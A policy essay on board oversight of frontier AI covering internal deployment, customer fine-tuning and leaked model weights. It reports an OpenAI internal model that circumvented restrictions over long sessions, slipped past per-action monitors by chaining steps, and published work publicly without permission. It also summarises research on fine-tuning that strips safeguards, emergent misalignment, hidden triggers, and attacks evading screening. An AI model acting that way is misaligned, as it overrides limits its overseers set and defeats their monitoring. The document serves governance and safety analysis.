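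Kwon and Casper (2026) compare public and internal use of AI models in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A public model refuses harmful requests and runs behind content filters, and customers use it through an interface that limits and records what they do. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Some can change the model's standing instructions, let it read private code, have it start training runs or put it in charge of other AI systems. Companies accept the extra risk because they know who the users are and because the model is more useful with fewer restrictions.

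When a public product misbehaves, customers, researchers and journalists notice. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, partly because users complained in public. Employees rarely complain in public about an internal model, so outsiders know mostly what the company chooses to tell them. Outside testing may also finish after broad internal use has begun. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said outsiders had finished their tests of scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before that point. Another said its external safety tests finished afterwards.

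### The argument for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, one of the groups that now evaluates OpenAI's models, argues for oversight of internal deployment. It begins with an economic argument. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose models can do some of their work will build its next models faster, which increases its lead and gives it still better models to do research with. It may then prefer to keep its best model to itself. Some models could be used only inside the company, so a veto over release would never apply to them.

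The report describes two dangers. First, a company could unknowingly give research work to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a model could gain access to more computing power and influence the design of its successors while appearing to do its job. Second, even with an obedient model, a single company whose AI research sped up greatly could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before governments or the public knew what it had built.

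Stix and her colleagues recommend several layers of protection, since any one of them may fail. Companies would test for scheming before internal use and restrict which employees can use a model, and for what. A dedicated board would oversee internal deployment decisions, and a second team would help supervise and enforce the rules. Before internal use, selected staff and government agencies would receive a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Companies would also plan with governments for emergencies that these measures fail to prevent. The proposed board would hold a safety veto only if it could refuse a deployment and its members did not answer to management.

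In 2025 the evidence for this argument was mostly forecasts and statements by executives. The report acknowledged that nobody outside the companies knew how carefully they handled internal use. Events in 2026 have strengthened the general case for oversight, but they give less support to the fear that models will scheme. In OpenAI's best-documented case, a model broke rules while trying to finish the work its users had given it.

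### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees used it.

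OpenAI first gave staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did. In some long sessions, the model worked around restrictions that OpenAI or a user had set. Existing tests had missed this because they suited models that worked for shorter periods and tended to give up when they met an obstacle. The safeguards also checked one action at a time, so they could allow each step in a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

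OpenAI then paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. A new monitor reviewed each session as a whole and could pause it and alert the user, who could let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI checked these changes by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and continued to adjust the monitor to interrupt less often.

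OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since then. The same day, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible, because the first covered one model that staff were using and the attack came from a hacking test. But a director who read only the first would have been poorly informed about what OpenAI's models were doing that month.

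OpenAI did not say who made these decisions or when the pause began, and it did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in its account. If the committee had voted on initial access, it would probably have approved it, because the existing tests showed no sign of this behaviour. It could still have required a small group of users and close monitoring, but OpenAI chose both anyway.

The committee could have contributed more when OpenAI restored access. By then the company had a list of faults, a description of its repairs and the results of the replay. Directors could have asked an outside evaluator to judge the actions the monitor missed. They could also have questioned the rule that lets the user dismiss an alarm, since someone waiting for a result has a reason to decide the alarm is false.

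OpenAI concludes that no set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company needs limited, monitored use to find what the tests miss. That is a good reason not to require a vote before every small trial. If employees could not use a model until its safety was certain, customers might be the first to discover its faults. A veto is easier to justify when management wants to move from a small trial to broad use, or to restore access after a serious fault.

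### Where testing ends and use begins

A veto over internal use needs a definition that separates use from testing, and developers do not distinguish the two consistently. In its account, OpenAI presents its lessons as coming from internal use, but one of its main examples happened during an internal evaluation. Testing and use can also overlap, as when a researcher asks a new model to repair the software that tests it.

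Kwon and Casper found that broad legal exemptions for research can leave it unclear when an experiment has become part of the company's operations. Internal models also change without the version numbers and launch dates of a public product. Employees may train a model further on company data or connect it to another system, perhaps without anyone regarding either change as a new deployment.

A model's permissions are easier to check than the purpose it is used for, so a committee could say that internal deployment begins when a model can alter a live system, reads real confidential data, or produces work that employees intend to keep. Editing the company's live code would then count as deployment, even if a manager calls it a pilot, while editing a copy that engineers delete afterwards would count as a test.

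This definition would not cover every danger. In July, OpenAI's agents reached live systems that nobody had meant to give them access to. Because the access was unintended, the company would still have classed the activity as a test. A committee therefore needs to set conditions for risky tests as well as hold a veto over internal deployment.

### OpenAI's stage reviews

A policy OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 requires a safety review before each new stage, so moving a model from research to internal use is a formal decision. IT之家 reports that once employees have the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-wide safeguards and live monitoring. It watches especially for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence of alignment during training will slow its releases.

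The review before internal deployment would be a convenient moment for a board committee to act. It happens before the model gets wider access, and the staff who conduct it must already have gathered evidence. Management would only need to send the committee that evidence in time and wait for an answer. The committee would not have to follow every experiment in the research stage.

OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be" overseen by the board's committee, so management could send the committee every important case or none. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is firmer. It gives the committee oversight of leadership's decisions on safeguards without any "may be", but it does not specify whether the committee must agree before employees begin using a model.

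The committee might have a stronger claim under the agreement with California, which gives it an approval right over "model development and deployment". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Some explicitly included internal use. If the agreement is read the same way, the committee's approval right would cover internal deployment too, though OpenAI's management could still argue that the veto covers only releases.

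OpenAI could settle the matter by replacing "may be" with "must be" for a defined group of decisions. The Next Web reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, which would be a natural place for such a rule. The rule could require the committee's consent before broad internal use of any model that is more capable than those already in use or has reached a Critical threshold. Managers would still decide whether to add a few colleagues to an approved trial.

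### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic CEO Amodei announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier of capability. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training such a model, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

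The rule exempts work on security, alignment and safety. Mathur reports that this work may begin once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. A new model could therefore spend its first two weeks looking for flaws in the company's defences, but not designing its successor. The exemption gives safety teams a head start with the best available tool, and without it the wait would slow their work too.

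It will sometimes be hard to classify a project as safety or capabilities research. For example, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning tasks to make its models better aligned, but a task that rewards honest work instead of cheating may also make a model better at the work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety and which counts as capabilities. A committee could reduce this problem by requiring a record of each exempt project and having someone outside the research team check a sample.

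The length of the wait also matters. Suppose a new model lets researchers work twice as fast as its predecessor did. During a 14-day wait, they use the old model and complete what would have taken seven days with the new one, so the wait delays their next model by about seven days. That is a modest setback for Anthropic, but it also does little to slow self-improvement.

Amodei's proposal for regulating frontier AI includes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. By the same calculation, this wait would delay the next model by 30 to 45 days. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If the company finished training important new models at that rate, some might be out of date before they could contribute to capabilities research. That would slow the cycle considerably, and a company that waited alone would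 risk falling behind its competitors.

A wait also gives directors time to act. A quarterly board meeting has only about a 15 percent chance of falling within a 14-day wait, but about a 66 percent chance for 60 days and 99 percent for 90. A committee would therefore need a special meeting to make much use of the wait in Anthropic's trial, while the proposed law would usually allow time for an ordinary one.

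But a wait ends by itself unless somebody can extend it. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, but the published accounts don't mention any outside body that can extend it for a particular model. Anthropic's present rule only postpones use. A committee could instead require that it see the results of those two weeks of safety work before deciding whether capabilities research can begin.

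### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers some internal use. The better reading of the European Union's AI Act appears to be that it does too. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The table compares the California and EU rules with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, drawing on Kwon and Casper for the laws and on OpenAI for its framework.

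| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use covered | Yes, but the law does not define key terms such as "extensively" | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | In some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight |
| Regular paperwork | A summary of internal use every quarter and a yearly review of the company's framework | A general safety framework; a detailed model report when the model goes on the market | A written justification for accepting a model's risks |
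| Changes to a model | No definition of which changes need a new disclosure between reports | A new assessment after a material change, which the company identifies | An updated report if a change materially undermines the justification, for models under EU law |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report at any stage of the model's life | Investigate, then decide whether the law requires a report |
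| Outside permission before use | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and two other American measures. It is often unclear which internal systems the rules cover. Companies assess a system at fixed times, although employees may change it every week. Regulators also depend on the company to tell them that a system exists, so they may not know what to ask for. They trace these gaps to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product before using it and that the danger begins when customers receive it.

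SB 53's quarterly summary illustrates the second gap. A company could give employees a model just after filing one summary, discover a fault, pause access and restore it before the next summary was due. The regulator would not learn of this until then unless it counted as a reportable incident. The summaries would be useful for finding patterns but would usually arrive too late to affect a particular decision.

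SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, which matters because they may be the only people who see an internal model misbehave. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires companies to summarise their internal use. It also requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection for employees in it. A bill in the US Congress would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, but they could enforce its rules only when the company released a system externally.

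Companies also write part of the rules themselves. Under its framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must record why, including the conditions in which that reasoning might fail. The board's committee receives "material updates" to the framework for oversight, but the framework does not require OpenAI to show directors each approval. The company may also have stricter rules elsewhere. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document for California's law and keeps a separate safety policy "for real". OpenAI similarly has both this framework and its *Preparedness Framework*, so a committee needs to know which document employees follow.

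Courts can act after harm has happened. In November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that Attorney General Rob Bonta said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The Hugging Face attack was one of them. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it cannot stop a particular model from reaching employees next week. The outside evaluators OpenAI let in that month are better placed to notice a problem early, because their first assessments cover training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

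### What remains after the company withdraws access

A company can withdraw an internal model more easily than a public one. It controls the computers and knows who the users are, and no customers will protest. Employees may have to return to an older tool. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo the work it has already done.

Code is likely to be the largest part of that work. Amodei has said that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper. Suppose a suspect model had contributed to 2,000 changes a week for six weeks, and an engineer needed half an hour to check each one. The review would take 6,000 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for 30 engineers. The engineers could do it only if the company had recorded which model contributed to each change.

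A review might also fail. OpenAI's framework lists the ability to insert subtle flaws that survive expert review as one sign of a higher level of loss-of-control risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI's long-running model did this. But if directors suspected that a model could do it, they would have little reason to trust a second reading of its code, and the company might have to restore older software and repeat weeks of work. The problem would be especially serious if the model had worked on the software that monitors other models.

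Switching a model off may be enough to protect a confidential file it has read, because a model does not necessarily retain the file after a session ends. But if the company has trained the model on that file, some of the information may remain in the weights and pass to later versions. The model may also have sent the data elsewhere. The amount of data could be large at a company with a popular service. Elon Musk has written that xAI's Grok will read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show users.

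A model's influence on later models is probably the hardest effect to undo. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model and, without permission, published it on a public code site as a contest submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it, and six later records in the contest cited the method. When another company tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the contest, Opus found the submission, used its ideas and credited it in its own entry.

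The technique in this case was useful and apparently did no harm. A flawed reward system or a biased set of training data could spread inside a company in much the same way, and researchers might not connect a fault in next year's model with work that an earlier model did in its first week. Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces this risk, because a model that the company withdraws during the wait should not yet have contributed to capabilities research. If the committee first considers the model six months later, the company may already have used it to help train a successor.

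## Customer fine-tuning: letting outsiders change the model

When a company sells fine-tuning access, outsiders decide what the model learns next. The company can ask its own employees how they changed a model, but it may know little about these customers beyond a name and a payment card. Each customer's fine-tuned model differs from the one the company tested before release.

### How a hosted service works

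The customer picks one of the developer's models and supplies material to train it on. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, the material is a set of requests with the answers the customer wants. A law firm might upload old contracts with the summaries its lawyers wrote. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. In preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each request and marks the better one.

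In reinforcement fine-tuning, which works like a developer's own RL run, the customer supplies requests and a reward rule that scores the model's answers. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a puzzle in which the model has to put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 so that the result is 100. The reward rule could be a short program that checks the result. Customers can also use another AI model or their own web service to score answers. Google Cloud lets them combine up to 16 reward functions and weight each one.

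The service often leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works on the large grids of numbers, called matrices, that make up a model:

new matrix = W + B × A

W is an original matrix, and B and A are two thin ones that the service trains. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model and thousands of small adapters, so each new variant costs the provider little.

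The provider keeps the finished variant's weights on its own machines and gives the customer a private address to send requests to. Microsoft and Google both let customers train a variant again, so a variant may be several rounds of training away from the model the developer tested.

### Which models customers can change

In November 2026 none of the three largest American developers appeared to offer open fine-tuning of its strongest model, though some may have private arrangements with particular customers.

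OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to train new models from 6 January 2027. They can use their existing tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money, and there is no public evidence that it acted for safety.

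Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's decision about its own service may not determine whether customers can fine-tune a model. In June 2026 Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, by invitation only. If OpenAI's committee refused to open a model for fine-tuning, it would need to know whether the refusal also bound Microsoft.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, ten days after the launch of the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon. The November launch notices for Gemini 4 models describe many features but do not mention tuning. In August, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash.

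Many customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. As of July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model that customers could fine-tune: Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists far newer Claude models on Bedrock, but customers can't fine-tune those.

The table compares these models with each developer's latest flagship, as listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

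| Service | Models customers could tune in 2026 | Developer's flagship in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, for a shrinking group of existing customers | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash with examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash with reward rules | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2 |

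### Why approval of the base model does not carry over

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of them before fine-tuning and 88.8 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

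The tuning cost $0.20, according to a 2024 policy brief that some of the researchers wrote for Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The tuned model also complied with kinds of request that the training examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that tuning had broadly removed the model's safeguards, exposing behaviour it was already capable of. They got similar results with examples that were not openly harmful and that OpenAI's content filter did not flag.

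Customers can cause some of this damage by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. A deliberate attack raised it much more, but an honest business would have had no reason to suspect that ordinary data had made the model less safe.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old, and providers have since added checks. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning through commercial services removed the safeguards of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The paper also found signs that newer models were more vulnerable, so better base models may not solve the problem.

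Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

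The researchers had chosen the eight questions to bring out the effect, and it appeared much less often on a wider set. Two of their comparisons still matter for anyone who has to check variants. When they changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the tuned model did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was the same. The effect therefore depended on context that a search for bad code would miss. They also made a variant that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, so it would probably pass any test without that trigger.

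Other teams have reproduced the main result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Betley's team reported rates as high as 50 percent in some models in its January 2026 *Nature* paper.

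Reward rules can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in narrow subjects, and it became misaligned more broadly. They also largely restored a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples, so a provider that catches a faulty variant may be able to repair it.

### How well providers can screen a job

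A provider can inspect the training data, test the finished variant and monitor its use. Microsoft described the first two in 2025. Its software scans the uploaded data, rejects the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tells the customer which categories of harm it found. It then tests the trained variant for harmful answers before the customer can use it.

The first check works best on openly harmful data. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which every training example was harmless, as was every answer the variant later gave. The harmful information lay in a pattern across many answers, which the attacker could decode. The method worked on OpenAI's service, though the researchers used it only to extract answers to multiple-choice questions, which is much less than a full set of instructions.

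Reward rules are even harder to inspect. Software can scan a file of examples, but if the customer's web service does the scoring, the provider may see only the scores.

A more thorough check is to have an AI agent investigate the training data, the original model and the variant. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested such an agent on eight kinds of attack that ordinary content filters miss and on five harmless variants. At its best, the agent caught 56.2 percent of the attacks while flagging 1 percent of the harmless jobs.

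Suppose that a service has 300 customers who each run two jobs a week, or about 30,000 jobs a year, and that one job in a thousand is an attack. With those error rates:

- attacks caught: 30 × 0.562 = about 17
- attacks missed: about 13
- harmless jobs wrongly flagged: 29,970 × 0.01 = about 300

A small team could examine the six or so jobs flagged each week. But more than 90 percent of those jobs would be harmless, and 13 attackers a year would still get a working variant. Real attackers would also adapt to the agent once they knew about it. Screening of this quality may be enough for a model that can do little damage, but it is not enough for one that can break into well-defended computers.

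### Three decisions of very different size

A developer that offers fine-tuning decides separately which models can be fine-tuned, which methods and customers to permit, and whether to accept each job.

Developers rarely open a model to customer fine-tuning. Google's notices for most of November 2026 include only one such step, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company has to build the service, set prices and write instructions for customers, so a board has plenty of time to learn of the plan. The board can also examine good evidence, because the developer's staff can act as malicious customers before the service opens and measure how dangerous a variant they can make, as OpenAI did before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models.

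OpenAI's committee may not have a clear right to review this decision. Its power to halt is clear only for releases, and a manager could argue that opening fine-tuning for a model already on sale releases nothing new. The experiments above are a strong reason to reject that argument, since the customer gets a model that may lack the safeguards on which the original approval depended. A written rule should explicitly require the committee's consent to open a model to fine-tuning.

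The second decision comes up perhaps a few times a year, when the company wants to add reward rules to a service that accepted only examples, or to admit customers it had excluded. Such a change can matter as much for safety as first opening the service to customers, because each training method needs different checks. Managers may see it as a product improvement.

There are far too many individual fine-tuning jobs for directors to review. Microsoft has not published a count, but *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, mentions hundreds of customers for tuned versions of those two models alone. In the example above, a committee that spent ten minutes on each job would need 5,000 hours a year.

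### Approval by class

A committee could instead approve classes of jobs, each defined by the type of base model, the type of customer and the permitted methods. The committee would set conditions for each class, and staff or software would accept the jobs that met them. The table gives an example, using the High and Critical thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Routine | Restricted | Exceptional |
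|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Below High | High | Critical, or any model with reduced safeguards |
| Customers | Businesses with a confirmed identity | Businesses the developer has vetted and invited | One named organisation at a time |
| Methods | Examples and preferences | Also reward rules that staff can read in full | Only those the committee lists |
| Data check | Automatic scan | Scan, AI audit and human review of flagged jobs | Human review of every job |
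| Retest before use | 300 harmful requests | The same, plus tests of dangerous abilities | The full set of tests for a new release |
| Who accepts a job | Software | Safety team | Safety team, after the committee approves the customer |
| Approval expires after | One year | Six months | The end of the project |

Providers already use parts of this scheme. Microsoft invites customers to tune GPT-5, and Google limits the cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models to organisations it has approved. Microsoft's service automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000. The customer can then resume the job with no further limit, so the pause protects only the customer's budget. A provider could also pause a job automatically when a safety test fails.

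The figure of 300 requests is based on the chance that an unsafe variant would pass the test. If a variant would give harmful answers to 1 percent of such requests, the chance that it would refuse all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, though only for requests like those in the test. It gives no assurance that a variant has no hidden trigger, which is one reason to vet customers as well as models. A variant would need a new test each time the customer retrained it.

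The committee would also decide in advance what suspends a class. Any of these events could do so:

- a variant in use gives someone serious help with an attack or a weapon
- outside researchers publish a way past the checks, and the developer's staff confirm that it works
- the share of variants that fail the retest doubles within a month
- the provider changes its tests and has not yet tried the new version on variants with known faults

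An incident on OpenAI's service illustrates the last condition. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a variant had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence but did not explain the cause. The error here seems to have blocked a harmless customer. An error in the other direction could let dangerous variants through without anyone complaining.

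During a suspension, the provider would accept no new jobs in that class, and staff would decide which existing variants were safe to keep running. As with a training run, the class would reopen only after a committee vote.

### Should a board be involved at all?

Management has a reasonable case for keeping these decisions to itself. The provider holds the weights, and it can switch off a customer's variant more easily than a model that millions of people use, because only one customer would lose service. A mistake in opening fine-tuning therefore looks easy to correct, and part-time directors could focus on decisions that are harder to reverse.

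This works only if the provider notices the problem. Public complaints would be rare, as with internal use, because usually only one customer and its users see a private variant's answers. An attacker who removed the safeguards on purpose will not report doing so. Monitoring can catch some misuse, but the attack by Davies and colleagues produced only answers that looked harmless.

Old variants can also stay in use for a long time. OpenAI shuts down tuned models along with their base models, but Microsoft supports some variants after the base model is retired. A customer in 2027 may be running a variant that has passed only the tests used in 2024. If approvals expired, the provider would have to test the variant again.

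Another argument is that many businesses need models that fit their own work. C3 AI, a business software company, uses a programming system that does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that a model passed 11 percent of the company's coding tests when it could only look up the documentation. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per response.

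Customers who are refused may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can tune without the developer's checks because the weights are published. In a reply to Austin's forum post *Request*, a business that ran a Korean-language editing service on tuned Gemini models said it would have to move to another platform if Google did not offer tuning for newer models. Moving is becoming easier. AWS has announced a tuning service for open-weight models that accepts the same kind of instructions as OpenAI's (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026), and the data company Snowflake offers a similar one (*Cortex Training*).

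Refusing to let customers fine-tune a model does little for safety if an open model is already just as dangerous. This argument is much weaker for a developer's strongest model, because an attacker cannot get the same abilities elsewhere. Some customers also choose open models for reasons other than being refused. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters first tried lightly tuning commercial models, which got better at the intended tasks but worse at others. It now starts with an open-weight model and trains it much more extensively than a typical hosted service would allow.

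A veto over the first two decisions would therefore affect customers little at present, since developers already withhold their flagship models from open tuning. It would matter if a developer reversed that policy, perhaps because a competitor had opened its best model to tuning first. For models below the High threshold, the committee could approve the routine class once a year and leave the rest to management.

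### Harm that outlasts the variant

Switching off a variant, like withdrawing any hosted model, does not undo the effects of its answers. A variant that gave bad medical advice may have influenced a patient's treatment months before anyone noticed.

The provider may not be able to find all the harmful answers. Microsoft's customers have run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If an average exchange takes 1,000 tokens, one trillion tokens is a billion exchanges. Software could search that many if the provider had kept them, but providers often promise business customers that they will delete them.

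An attacker can also train an open-weight model on a variant's answers, and the provider could not switch off the resulting copy.

Honest customers can pass on a fault in a similar way. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They tuned another copy of the same base model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before tuning and about 60 percent afterwards. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect did not generally appear when the two models were built on different base models.

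Customers of a fine-tuning service often share a base model, and many businesses use one model's answers as training examples for another. If a faulty fine-tuned variant has supplied such examples, the provider would have to find and retest every variant trained on them. To do that, it would need to ask customers where their data came from, and some would not know.

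## Handing over model weights: partners and the public

A provider can switch off a customer's fine-tuned variant because the weights never leave its machines. It loses that power when it gives someone a copy of the weights. The holder can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring and train it further on any data. They can also remove the model's refusals without having to get past the checks that a provider applies to customers fine-tuning a hosted model.

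Model weights are quick to copy. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes. Engineers can round each weight to half a byte, a process called quantisation, which shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes and usually makes the model only slightly less capable. An office connection of one gigabit a second could send the smaller file in under five minutes.

This also makes deletion hard to verify. A partner can sign a statement that it has deleted everything, and an auditor can search the machines the partner shows them, but neither proves that no copy remains on a backup in another building or a drive in an employee's desk. Investigators often look for a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. Quantising the weights changes the hash, so this search would miss a quantised copy.

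### Hosted, delivered or published

A developer can put its weights on a partner's cloud and still control them by renting the machines, deciding who may log in and forbidding the partner to use the model for its own purposes. It can instead deliver a copy for the partner to run itself, or publish the files for anyone to download.

| | Hosted on a partner's cloud | Delivered to a partner | Published |
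|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | The developer, for its customers | The partner | Anyone |
| Who can retrain it | The developer | The partner, whatever the contract permits | Anyone |
| What the developer sees of its use | Most of it | Only what the partner shares | Almost nothing |
| How the developer ends the arrangement | It shuts off access and deletes the files | It asks for deletion, then trusts the partner or inspects | It cannot |

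A hosted model can still reach the wrong people. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described a report that an unauthorised group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, said that thousands of people at those companies had probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. But Anthropic ran the service the group was using, so it could cut off access once it found the route. If the group had obtained the weights, it could have kept using the model.

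### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, only to selected researchers and approved applicants, case by case, according to CyberScoop. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also help send it to others, so shutting down one website would not have stopped the spread.

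The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's own and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker left in a unique code meant for tracing leaks. If so, Meta may have been able to identify the leaker, but the download was still available days later.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse. They thought its vetting had been minimal (U.S. Senate, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but the number of recipients mattered too. If each person with a copy has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent with ten holders and about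 63 percent with a thousand (1 − 0.999^1,000). A committee should therefore judge a delivery to hundreds of researchers almost as if it were a public release.

The French company Mistral shared a model with only a few customers, but it still leaked. It appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built it on Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, whose weights Meta had published. Mensch called it an old model, but The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests and ranked second to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

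The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model but not retrieve copies of it. Mistral's customer also had a business reason to protect the model, but a single employee was still able to leak it.

Neither leak seems to have led to a catastrophe, and both models were weak by the standards of 2026. A leaked copy of GPT-6 Astra would be much more dangerous, since that model can break into a well-defended browser.

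### Microsoft's rights to models that do not exist yet

Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not describe the guardrails or say who would decide whether they were appropriate.

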